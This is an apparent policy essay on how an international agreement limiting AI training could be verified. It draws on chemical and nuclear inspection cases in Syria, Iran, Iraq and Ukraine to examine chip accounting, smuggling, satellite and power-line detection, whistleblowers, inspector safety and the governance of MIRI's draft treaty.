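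In May 2026, inspectors discovered dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several undeclared locations, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Some of the rockets were of the type used in the Ghouta attack, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In June, Syria corrected its declaration by adding a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions. It regained its rights in July, and in August the OPCW watched it destroy 42 bombs. Inspectors are still searching, and on 24 November the Syrian state agency SANA reported that they had identified what was probably more weapons equipment earlier that month.

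The OPCW did well to keep insisting that Syria's declaration was incomplete instead of announcing that the country had disarmed. But it took a change of government to find the weapons. A similar delay would ruin an AI agreement, because the owner of a hidden data centre could train many models in ten years and copy them anywhere.

### Why nobody requests a challenge inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any facility in another member state. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. As far as is publicly known, no state has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, though the procedure seems well suited to finding undeclared sites.

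In his March 2026 account of the Syrian, Ukrainian and Sudanese cases, the OPCW chief mentioned no such request. On the alleged use of chemical weapons in Sudan, he said the OPCW had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action and had no authority to act on its own initiative.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies missed an obvious opportunity to request an inspection in April 2018. After a chemical attack on the town of Douma, they instead bombed sites that they linked to Syria's weapons programme. The article also questions their choice of one of the targets.

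Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. Suppose one is 70 per cent sure that a site is hiding something, and thinks inspectors would have a 50 per cent chance of finding proof if it is. It has a 35 per cent chance of being proved right and a 65 per cent chance of appearing to have made a false accusation. It may also have to reveal what its spies know. The host can keep inspectors out of the site itself for up to 108 hours after they enter the country, which is long enough to move a good deal of evidence. Asking for consultations or a technical visit is less confrontational, so governments usually try that first and often go no further.

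An AI agreement could easily make this worse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, requires challenge inspections to be approved by consensus in an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. This seems to let either country veto an inspection on its own territory. The chemical convention's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, would be much better, but with only two members it would need changing, perhaps by giving each country a fixed number of inspections that the other can't block.

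The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would spare governments having to accuse anyone. But an undeclared site has no meter or network tap to set off an alarm, so any trigger would have to rely on evidence from elsewhere, such as a large number of chips that nobody can locate.

### Counting chips from the factory

Chip accounting starts from the number of AI chips a country has obtained and subtracts all those it can explain:

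unexplained chips = made + imported − at declared sites − exported − scrapped

Choussat and Khoja's plan relies on this count because so few companies make the chips. According to MIRI's draft, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips use. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

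One post staffed around the clock at each of six factories would take about 31 inspectors, roughly the size of the team at Votkinsk. The inspectors would mainly compare production records with the number of wafers, memory units and finished chips they see. They couldn't search every worker's bag for chips.

Suppose a country has made or imported ten million AI chips. Inspectors can account for 8.6 million at declared sites, 900,000 that were exported and 400,000 that were scrapped. The remaining 100,000 are only 1 per cent of the total but would fill the hypothetical hall described earlier.

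The missing chips may have an innocent explanation. Some may have failed after the factory counted them or gone to a scrap dealer who kept no records. Others may be in university basements in groups too small to declare. If the records could be off by 1 per cent in either direction, an honest country could appear to be missing 100,000 chips, and a country hiding 100,000 could appear to be missing none. Inspectors would need records accurate to about 0.1 per cent to notice 10,000 hidden chips.

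Several rules in MIRI's draft would improve the records. Governments would have 120 days to register every large group of chips, with serial numbers where available, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the inspectorate certified their destruction, and factories that nobody could monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

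Most of these rules do little about chips that companies sold before the agreement. Suppose eight million of the country's ten million chips are old and their records are off by 1.2 per cent, while the records for the two million new ones are off by 0.2 per cent. The old chips then account for 96,000 of the 100,000 that might be missing. Perfect monitoring of the factories would rule out only the other 4,000.

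Monitoring chip factories early would help, because AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. If governments began several years before they limited training, most of the poorly recorded chips would be obsolete by the time the limits took effect.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling already makes the count for China very uncertain. MIRI's draft estimates that smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to one million H100 chips into the country, but gives no source. That many chips would fill one to ten of the imagined halls. Even if the true number is lower, smuggling on anything like this scale could easily exceed the 1 per cent error in the example.

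American officials check where sensitive exports end up. Wasil and colleagues describe the State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which examines deals in defence equipment before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. The Commerce Department, which controls exports of AI chips, posts only a few officers abroad to make such checks. If smugglers moved 100,000 chips in consignments of 64, they would need about 1,560 consignments. If officers could check 200 of these, they would see about one in eight. A buyer could also resell the chips the week after a visit.

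Customs and bank records cost less to search. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for regions that import far more chips than their declared data centres need, and for unusual payments to chip suppliers. Smugglers can use shell companies to disguise the payments, and a country that makes its own chips doesn't have to import them.

An agreement might also reduce the reasons to smuggle. MIRI's draft would normally allow chip sales between members if the inspectorate can track the chips. If Chinese companies could legally buy chips for declared data centres, buying them in secret would look much more suspicious. The draft also suggests that governments buy chips from owners or help pay to house them in monitored buildings. This could bring under monitoring many chips that people now hide only because they broke export rules, provided the governments didn't prosecute the owners.

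### What satellites and power lines reveal

The International Energy Agency has used satellites to track 93 AI factories, but following construction at a known address is much easier than finding a site that somebody wants to hide.

FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) shows that ordinary satellite photographs can contradict a company's account of its construction progress. In April 2025 the company Khazna said that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. A photograph from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not appear to be nearing completion until August.

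Aerial and satellite images can also expose broken rules. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but photographs from a plane showed 35 there in 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from that October showed 12.

Estimating a site's computing power is harder. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, estimates how much electricity a site can use by counting the cooling units outside and working out how much heat they can remove. FAS reports that this method gave a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, while the published figure was 300. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that range corresponds to 133,000 to 333,000 chips, and the difference of 200,000 is more than the imagined hall would hold. Photographs can't show how fast the cooling fans are turning, and some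 of Amazon's data centres may have no clear cooling equipment outside.

Experts disagree about how small a site satellites can find. MIRI's draft rates satellite images as very useful for finding sites with 10,000 H100 chips and somewhat useful for those with 1,000. FAS is more cautious, concentrating on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, or about 33,000 to 67,000 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each. It warns that even these may look too ordinary to identify unless their location is already known. Smaller data centres can sit inside existing offices or factories, leaving no new construction for satellites to photograph.

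This disagreement arises partly because FAS studied commercially available images, whereas the MIRI draft assumes that intelligence agencies will combine images with other evidence. Heat sensors may narrow the gap. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels, which might show whether a suspicious warehouse gives off far more heat than its neighbours.

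Electricity use provides another lead. A site with 100,000 chips needs about 150 megawatts, and the power lines for that are hard to hide. Burying them would take a long time, and the digging would be visible to satellites. Wasil and colleagues note that a government could put the data centre inside a power plant, or build it underground and pump the heat into a large body of water. It could also convert a factory that already uses a lot of power. For this reason the MIRI draft suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter. If a country had 100 plants with that much power, a team that made 20 visits a year would take five years to see them all. A government could also convert a plant after the inspectors had visited it.

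### People who talk

An insider can reveal the location of a site that satellites would miss. MIRI's draft rates whistleblower programmes as very useful for international checks on hidden clusters of every size down to 16 chips. It gives very few other methods this rating at the smallest sizes.

The chance that someone reports an undeclared site rises quickly with the number of people who know about it. Suppose a hidden data centre needs 200 people who know what it is for, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 18 per cent a year, and with 1,000 people it is about 63 per cent.

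Iraq is a reason not to rely on such estimates. If each of the 27,000 people in its nuclear programme had even a one in 10,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would have been 93 per cent. Yet much of the programme stayed secret until after the 1991 Gulf War. Most of the workers probably didn't know what they were building, and those who did had good reason to fear for their families if they talked.

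Rewards work better where the law protects people. Wasil and colleagues cite the US securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people shared $83 million for exposing how the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. An engineer who reports a secret government project would need a safe way out of the country more than a payment, and other governments could promise safe exit in advance.

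A determined government can also stop its employees from contacting inspectors. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews to give employees a chance to speak. Inspectors could hold these interviews only at listed sites, but staff there may know that former colleagues have moved to a secret project.

### How small a hidden cluster can be and still matter

No inspectorate could find every pair of AI chips, so an agreement needs a size threshold below which inspectors don't search. MIRI's draft sets this at 16 H100 chips or the equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Anything larger would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Few individuals own that many chips, so the rule would hardly affect hobbyists.

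The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one hundredth of the threshold used in the examples so far. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach each threshold, under the same assumptions about chips as before. The last column gives the draft's assessment of satellite images.

| Chips | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations | Usefulness of satellite images |
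|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | High |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months | High |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Some |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 79 years | None |
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years | None |

MIRI assumes that the chips run two and a half times as fast by using less precise arithmetic, in which case 16 chips would take two years rather than five to reach 10²⁴ operations. MIRI considers two years slow enough to be impractical, but adds that the limit might have to fall to eight chips.

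One objection is that a limit of 16 chips is far too low. The largest training runs haven't caused a catastrophe, and they use about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take 16 chips about 2,000 years. Even if better algorithms made training ten times as efficient, 64 chips would still need about 50 years to match those runs. A higher limit would also spare inspectors from searching for many small clusters that universities and companies use for harmless work.

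The two sides use different danger levels. Those who object assume that today's largest models are safe enough, while MIRI wants to limit training to well below that scale because nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous. At MIRI's assumed speed, 64 chips would reach its threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about six months. Someone who accepts that threshold therefore has good reason to reject a limit of 64 chips.

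The threshold largely determines whether a small inspectorate can find an undeclared site. To finish a run of 10²⁶ operations within a year, a cheating government needs about 8,000 of the chips in the table. They would require a site of about 12 megawatts with a substantial staff, which satellites might find and an insider might report. A run of 10²⁴ operations in the same time needs only about 80 chips, which could run in an ordinary office building, and a count of ten million chips would not reveal that they were missing.

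Small clusters could also be combined. If a government hid 100 clusters of 16 chips and trained one model across all of them without losing efficiency, the training run would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 18 days. The MIRI draft forbids linking small clusters in this way, but inspectors would have to know about the clusters to enforce the rule. Some training methods may also make a small hidden share of a country's chips more useful than its size suggests.

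MIRI's draft would leave most of the search for small clusters to national authorities, which can demand sales records, question technicians and send in the police. It gives them two years to find every cluster of more than 16 chips. This should work reasonably well against private companies and smugglers, but not against a government that is hiding the chips itself. In that case, the international inspectors would have to rely on defectors, foreign intelligence and errors in the government's records.

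## What happens to inspectors when a state turns hostile

A government that hides chips may want to get rid of the people looking for them. It can refuse inspectors visas, lock them out of buildings or arrest them, and a war can endanger them even if nobody means them harm. Sceptics of small inspection teams argue that five people learn too little to justify those risks. Iran is the most important recent case, because inspectors there lost access in stages before two wars drove them out.

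### How inspectors lost sight of Iran's uranium

Iran applied the Additional Protocol from January 2016, which let IAEA inspectors visit places outside its declared nuclear facilities. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021, and since then inspectors have also had no access to the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

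Inspectors had already found signs of undeclared work. In 2018 Israel publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, and the IAEA took samples there the following year. Samples from this and other undeclared places contained man-made uranium particles. Iran insisted it had declared everything, but Grossi said in March 2025, in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, that this was inconsistent with the samples. He still wanted to know where the material, or the equipment it had contaminated, had gone.

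Iran also influenced who could inspect it. In September 2023 it barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. They included experts in uranium enrichment, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi*. By March 2025 it had refused another four experienced inspectors after suggesting it might accept them. The IAEA has a large staff and could send others, but a team of five AI inspectors might include only two people who can read training code. A host that objected to both would leave the team able to verify very little.

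Even so, inspectors kept a precise count of the uranium that mattered most, which Iran was enriching to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. Grossi told the IAEA's board in March 2025 that this stock had grown from 182 to 275 kilograms in one quarter. It reached about 441 kilograms by 13 June, and inspectors had verified 98 per cent of that amount themselves.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board, which represents 35 member states, found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. The board also found that the IAEA couldn't verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate visit. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the IAEA cancelled the visit. Fifteen months later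 Iran still hadn't told inspectors exactly where the plant was. Farrey (2026) complained about this in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* on behalf of Britain, France, Germany and the United States.

The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. A team that had stayed in Tehran throughout the war left unharmed on 4 July.

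| Period | Where inspectors could go in Iran |
|---|---|
| February 2021 to 12 June 2025 | Declared nuclear facilities, but not the centrifuge workshops |
| 13 June to late August 2025 | Nowhere |
| Late August 2025 to 27 February 2026 | The Bushehr power plant, then other undamaged facilities |
| 28 February to May 2026 | Nowhere |
| June to November 2026 | Bushehr only |

The partial return took months of negotiation. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation by law, and the IAEA replied that a national law couldn't change its rights under the safeguards agreement. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections. Iran counted 11 inspections by 11 November, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), but none was at a bombed site. On 20 November the IAEA's board asked for a full account of the uranium, and Iran declared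 the Cairo agreement over the same day. It still admitted inspectors to undamaged sites until the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

In June 2026 an interim deal between Washington and Tehran seemed to offer a way for inspectors to return. Grossi said it explicitly gave the IAEA the job of supervising work on the nuclear material, which would require inspections. But Iran's foreign ministry denied that inspectors were due to visit the bombed sites (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026, *IAEA chief confirms inspections of Iran nuclear sites*). The fighting then resumed. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA blames the United States for breaking the deal within weeks.

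The board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. In mid-November the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said Iran would grant no access to the damaged sites until the war was over for good and Iran's conditions were met (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). A few days later Grossi said he could not say where the material was or what had happened to it. He added that Iran used to cite the safety of the sites but now wanted a wider political agreement first (Asharq Al-Awsat reported both remarks). The next day the four Western governments accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

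### Whether inspection failed in Iran

Inspections in Iran achieved much of what their designers could have hoped for. Inspectors found undeclared material with a few swabs, and through regular visits they tracked the enriched uranium almost to the kilogram. The IAEA told governments plainly what it could no longer verify. It was less successful away from the declared sites, especially after 2021, when it could no longer track centrifuge production.

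The inspectors had not found that Iran was building a bomb, and the board didn't claim they had. Najafi (2026) stresses in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that the IAEA has never reported the diversion of even a gram. That is a fair point about declared material, but it doesn't explain the particles found elsewhere.

Iran has accused the IAEA of helping its attackers. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, rejected this, saying nobody could believe that an IAEA report would trigger military action, according to The National (2025). Israel attacked the day after the IAEA board's vote. It can hardly have planned its campaign in that time, but the timing made the accusation easy to believe in Tehran. A future host might conclude that cooperating with inspectors gives its enemies a pretext for an attack and a list of targets.

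The attacks damaged Iran's enrichment plants and also stopped inspectors from keeping track of its enriched uranium. The IAEA's standard is to check highly enriched uranium every month, but by November 2026 inspectors had not seen Iran's for 17 months. Early in 2026 the IAEA noticed on satellite images that vehicles were regularly visiting the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but it couldn't tell what they were carrying. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but what happened to the rest is even less certain.

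So it seems more accurate to say that war stopped the inspections than that inspection failed. The two sides disagree about who is keeping inspectors out now. Najafi argues that Iran can't safely admit anyone while attacks continue, and points out that the IAEA stopped work first. Farrey replies that, according to the IAEA, no technical or nuclear safety reason now prevents inspectors from entering the damaged sites. The Jerusalem Post reported that Grossi has also noted that his staff kept inspecting in Ukraine, which he considers a worse war zone.

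Iran's argument is convincing for the weeks of bombing. It is weaker for the long quiet periods, and weaker still for the written report Iran owes the IAEA on the uranium, since nobody has to enter a damaged tunnel to write it. However, a truthful report would show Israel and the United States where to strike next. Gharibabadi made a similar complaint about visits, which he said were probably meant to measure how well American weapons had worked. Whatever his motives, inspectors' findings do go to the IAEA's board, on which the United States has a seat.

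An AI agreement could face the same problem if one country sabotaged another's data centre. Inspectors who came to check the surviving chips would also find out whether the sabotage had worked.

### Attacks in Syria and Ukraine

Inspectors and monitors have faced much greater physical danger in Syria and Ukraine. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) ran the largest mission in Ukraine, sending unarmed civilians to watch the conflict in the east from 2014 to 2022.

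| Date | Who | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2013 | UN chemical weapons team near Damascus | Snipers hit the leading car | No injuries; the team changed cars and completed its visit |
| 25 April 2014 | Foreign military inspectors in Sloviansk, Ukraine | Separatists seized them and called them spies | All free by 3 May |
| 27 May 2014 | OPCW and UN convoy in northern Syria | A bomb hit one car, and gunmen held some of the team | All returned safely, without reaching the site |
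| Late May 2014 | Eight OSCE monitors in eastern Ukraine | Separatists seized two groups of four | All free after about a month |
| 23 April 2017 | OSCE patrol in the Luhansk region | A car probably hit a mine | One paramedic died and two monitors were hurt |
| 17 April 2018 | UN security team in Douma, Syria | Shooting and an explosion | OPCW inspectors arrived four days later |
| 1 March 2022 | Ukrainian member of the OSCE mission in Kharkiv | Shelling while she was getting supplies for her family | She died |
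| April 2022 | Three Ukrainian OSCE staff in the occupied east | The Russian-backed authorities arrested them | Courts gave them 13 or 14 years in prison |
| December 2024 | IAEA staff changing shifts in Ukraine | A drone destroyed the back of their car | No injuries |

These incidents don't suggest that being small puts a team in more danger. The OSCE had hundreds of monitors in Ukraine, and the mine would have been just as deadly to a smaller mission, though with fewer cars on the road that mission would have been less likely to hit it. But a small team loses a larger share of its capacity when inspectors are seized or hurt. If separatists had seized four inspectors from a team of five, the inspectorate would have had to stop work.

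Local employees were detained the longest. The foreign monitors seized in 2014 came home within weeks, partly because several governments demanded their release, while the Ukrainians arrested in 2022 received long prison sentences. An AI inspectorate might want to hire local engineers and interpreters, who are cheaper and speak the language, but their own government could pressure them in ways that foreign staff would not face.

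Danger can also reduce what a mission sees, even when nobody expels it. After the death in 2017, the OSCE told its patrols to stay on paved roads, so they could have missed tanks hidden down dirt tracks.

The IAEA's small teams at Ukraine's nuclear power plants are a more encouraging example. They have been there continuously since September 2022, mainly to report on safety. In October 2025, they reported that the Khmelnytskyi plant had lost an outside power line (Kitsell, 2025, *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine*). But neither side gains much by hiding a power failure from them, and both Kyiv and Moscow discuss the teams' work with the IAEA. A host conducting a forbidden training run would be far less willing to help inspectors stay.

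### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

Separatists in Ukraine had no good evidence for calling their prisoners spies, but the same accusation against inspectors in Iraq was partly justified. From 1991, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for chemical, biological and missile programmes, while the IAEA searched for nuclear ones. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its specialists and supplied it with intelligence, including photographs from an American U-2 spy plane. UNSCOM could hardly have worked without this help, because Iraq was hiding evidence from it.

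Later in the 1990s UNSCOM also began intercepting Iraqi radio traffic to find out how the security services, which also protected Saddam Hussein, were moving evidence around. In January 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that American intelligence agencies had used this operation to gather information for themselves. Scott Ritter, an American who had led many inspections, also accused Washington of taking over the operation. American officials said they had been helping UNSCOM uncover Iraq's concealment, and UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, denied having let anyone use it for spying.

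Both accounts may be partly true, because the same recordings could reveal a hidden missile and who guarded the president. UNSCOM might have had a legitimate reason to collect them, but it couldn't control what a government did with its copy.

It is hard to say how much access UNSCOM lost because of the spying. Iraq had obstructed inspectors from the beginning, and it expelled the Americans among them in November 1997, more than a year before newspapers reported the spying. UNSCOM left Iraq on 16 December 1998, just before American and British aircraft began bombing targets that included the security services. The reports made Iraq's complaints more credible and weakened support for UNSCOM in the Security Council, which replaced it a year later.

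Weapons inspections in Iraq didn't resume until November 2002. By then American agencies had mistakenly concluded that the country's weapons programmes were continuing, with no inspectors there who might have corrected them.

UNSCOM's successor put its inspectors on the UN payroll and aimed to take intelligence from governments without giving any back. An AI inspectorate could copy both rules if it were an international institution. In an agreement between only the United States and China, the inspectors would work for the rival government, and each host would assume that some of them were spies. Planning for that from the start, by limiting what inspectors can see and carry out of the building, would probably be safer than relying on promises.

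### What peacekeeping research adds

Unarmed observers have also served in many UN peacekeeping missions, alongside soldiers and police. *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, 2013) compared monthly killings of civilians in African civil wars between 1991 and 2008 with the number of UN personnel of each kind. Killings fell as the UN sent more troops and police, but were higher where there were more observers.

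This doesn't necessarily mean that observers make matters worse, because the UN tends to send missions where the violence is already bad. Suppose a violent conflict has 100 killings a month and a quieter one has 10, and observers reduce killings by a fifth wherever they go. If 80 per cent of observer missions go to violent conflicts, the average with observers is

0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 8 = 65.6 killings a month.

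If only 20 per cent of the conflicts without observers are violent, the average across that whole group is 28. Observers would then appear to more than double the killing, even though they had reduced it. Researchers can adjust for how violent a conflict was beforehand, but it is harder to adjust for everything diplomats knew when they chose where to send a mission.

Observers and troops both go to dangerous places, so the difference between them is still informative. Troops can stand between two armies or guard a town, but observers can only report what they see. This fits the break-even rule, under which detection deters only when a loss follows.

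The study provides little evidence about the safety of inspectors because it counted only civilian deaths, not those of observers. Armed guards would not be an obvious remedy for an AI inspectorate either. No great power would admit foreign troops to protect inspectors at its data centres, and a few guards couldn't resist its army anyway.

### When losing inspectors is a warning

Supporters of small inspectorates can reasonably reply that a government that expels or harms inspectors alerts the world that something is wrong, and that a few inspectors are enough to provide this warning. In December 2002 North Korea expelled the last two IAEA inspectors at its Yongbyon nuclear site. It announced its withdrawal from the non-proliferation treaty within two weeks and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The expulsion of two inspectors had given other governments almost four years' notice, but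 they spent much of that time negotiating and failed to stop the test.

The strength of the warning depends on how often honest governments also expel inspectors. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a host is cheating, and that a cheating host expels inspectors with a probability of 50 per cent in a given year. If an honest host does so with a probability of only 5 per cent, an expulsion raises the chance of cheating to

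(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 71 per cent.

If war or a diplomatic quarrel makes an honest host 25 per cent likely to expel inspectors, an expulsion raises the estimated chance that the host is cheating to only 33 per cent. Iran's refusal of access to inspectors since June 2025 is ambiguous for this reason. A country hiding uranium for a bomb would keep inspectors out, but so might one that feared another air strike.

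Governments also have to respond quickly. Almost 15 months passed between the IAEA board's finding against Iran and its report to the Security Council. Farrey presents the delay as patience, since it gave Iran more time to cooperate. In that time, the imagined hall with 100,000 chips could have finished 15 runs of 10²⁶ operations, one after another. Even then, the report was largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto new sanctions, according to Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*. The United States and China both have that veto, so an AI agreement between them would need another way to respond.

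The two governments could agree in advance how to respond if a host keeps inspectors out. After seven days, for example, the other side could stop selling the host chips, and after a month it could stop observing the agreement's limits itself. Starting with small steps would give an honest host time to clear up a misunderstanding. A host that feared spying by its rival could also invite inspectors from a neutral country.

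Arresting inspectors is an even clearer warning than expelling them, but it also makes it harder for their government to respond. That government may delay sanctions while it negotiates for their release, and it might even give up some of its demands to get them back. Inspectors are most useful as a warning if they can get home before their government has to decide how to respond.

### What AI inspectors would face in peacetime

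Violence seems unlikely at an American or Chinese data centre in peacetime. Most of the deaths and injuries above happened in or near active fighting, and both governments would want to avoid the scandal of an inspector's death. Detention is a more realistic danger. In December 2018, shortly after Canada arrested an executive of the Chinese company Huawei at America's request, China detained the Canadians Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. It released them in September 2021, on the day the executive was allowed to go home. Kovrig was a Canadian diplomat on leave to work for a research organisation, so he had no diplomatic immunity.

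Inspectors would need immunity from arrest. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors much the same protection from arrest as diplomats, and also protects their papers and living quarters. An AI agreement could do the same and add a right to leave the country at any time. A host could still expel an inspector it accused of stealing secrets, and a government might use this to remove the most capable inspectors, as Iran did by refusing to accept them. The agreement could limit each side to a few expulsions or refusals a year and require it to accept a replacement within days.

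Surveillance of the inspectors is close to certain. Both countries have capable intelligence services, and inspectors living beside an AI laboratory would be obvious targets. A host that reads their messages could learn which computing jobs they suspect and alter the records before they see them. It might also work out what their government's spies know. For example, if inspectors asked for the logs of one rack of chips, the host would guess that somebody had told them about it. They could instead ask for the logs of 20 racks, 19 of them chosen at random, so that the host couldn't tell which one they had been tipped off about.

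Recruitment of inspectors is probably the most serious danger, because it could go unnoticed for years. The host might bribe or blackmail an inspector into overlooking a violation. An inspector's own government might ask for trade secrets that have nothing to do with compliance, and a third country might offer money for both. Laboratories could also legally tempt inspectors with well-paid jobs.

Pairing inspectors of different nationalities would make it harder for the host state to recruit them. If the host had a 5 per cent chance of recruiting any one inspector, and the attempts were independent, it would have only a 0.25 per cent chance of recruiting both members of a pair. In practice the chance would be higher, since one of them might help to recruit the other. But pairing would halve the number of places a small team could watch at once. Under a two-country agreement, the governments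 would have to bring in inspectors from other countries to make mixed pairs, and both would want to approve them.

Rotating inspectors gives a host less time to influence any one of them, but it also exposes the laboratory's secrets to more people. If a team of five were completely replaced every six months, 50 people would see those secrets in five years. Replacing inspectors every two years might be a reasonable compromise, though they would still leave soon after they had come to understand the laboratory. In a war, travel can be the most dangerous part of the job. The drone in Ukraine hit the IAEA's car during a rotation, and Grossi said difficult conditions had delayed another rotation a few months later.

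Remote instruments such as power meters put fewer people at risk, but a host state can disconnect them. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras after the agency's board criticised the country. An AI inspectorate that relied on instruments would need a rule that treats the loss of several instruments like the expulsion of inspectors. It should also keep a copy of their readings outside the country, so that earlier data survives if the host disconnects them.

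If one side considered attacking the other's data centres, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine, its own inspectors would be living next to the targets, and it would want to bring them home first. But the host would remember that UNSCOM left Baghdad just before the bombing, and might take the departure of a few engineers as a sign that an attack was coming. To avoid this misunderstanding, the two governments could publish rotation dates months in advance and agree to explain any unplanned departure over their AI hotline.

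## Who would staff and direct an AI inspectorate

An inspectorate needs enough inspectors to pair and rotate them, and someone with the authority to send them on inspections. Proposals for AI inspectorates cover this authority in more detail than the number of inspectors. Three proposals describe a body that would carry out inspections, but none includes a staff number.

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025. It would set up a Coalition Technical Body to coordinate verification. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would supervise that body. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, University of Cambridge, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of national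 institutes and add inspections last. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would copy the institutional form of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, and combine it with a monitoring network inspired by the 337 facilities used to detect nuclear tests.

| | Coalition Technical Body | International AI Agency | OPCW-style organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | As many states as possible, but the US and China control the council | Probably the US and its allies, without China | Many states |
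| Who orders an inspection | The council for suspected sites; constant checks at declared ones | Not specified | Automatic triggers, a member's request or a routine schedule |
| Access | Declared sites at all times, suspected sites within 24 hours | Perhaps randomly chosen chips and racks in the largest data centres | Left to later work |
| Number of staff | None given | None given | None given |
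| Funding | Council members | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who decides that a violation occurred | The council | Not specified, though members would refuse chips to states that fall short | Not specified |

### Vetoes over money and findings

In MIRI's draft, the Executive Council decides policy, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General who runs the technical body. It also decides whether a government has broken the agreement. Because it acts by consensus, either government could apparently block a challenge inspection or a finding that it had broken the agreement.

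The accused's ability to block an official finding would matter less between the United States and China than it would for smaller members. The technical body has to pass everything it learns to both governments, unfiltered, and each government also runs its own verification effort with its intelligence services. Each could therefore decide for itself whether the other was cheating. The draft even lets a government with credible evidence act alone, as a last resort by sabotaging or bombing a data centre, and has the council review the action afterwards. Smaller members have fewer satellites and spies, so they would depend much more on the official finding.

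The IAEA's board can outvote a minority, as it did when it reported Iran to the Security Council, but a council of two can't outvote either member. The draft allows more members, but adding them wouldn't help unless the United States and China also gave up their vetoes. A smaller change would be to let the Director-General report facts to all members without waiting for the council to decide whether they show a violation. For example, the Director-General could report that 100,000 chips had run for 60 days with no declaration.

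Each government could also block the inspectorate's work through its budget. Only council members pay for the regular budget, and they have to agree on its size and their shares. If they split it equally and one stopped paying, the inspectorate would lose half its income. A treaty could keep last year's budget in place when the council can't agree, but it couldn't force anyone to pay.

The Director-General would serve four years and could serve four more if the council reappointed them. A Director-General who hopes for a second term has a reason not to upset either government towards the end of the first. A single longer term would remove that pressure.

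### When no inspector is available

Under MIRI's draft, any training run above 10²² operations needs written approval from inspectors representing the United States and China, who must be at the site, so a shortage of inspectors would hold up training. Either side can refuse approval. If the technical body can't establish what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off. MIRI cites the American meat industry as a precedent for a constant government presence, since a plant can't slaughter animals unless federal inspection staff are there.

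In the reference case, a shortage of inspectors leaves most of the work unchecked. MIRI's rule is safer because it stops the work until someone can check it. It also gives companies a strong reason to want an inspectorate that is well staffed, or at least quick.

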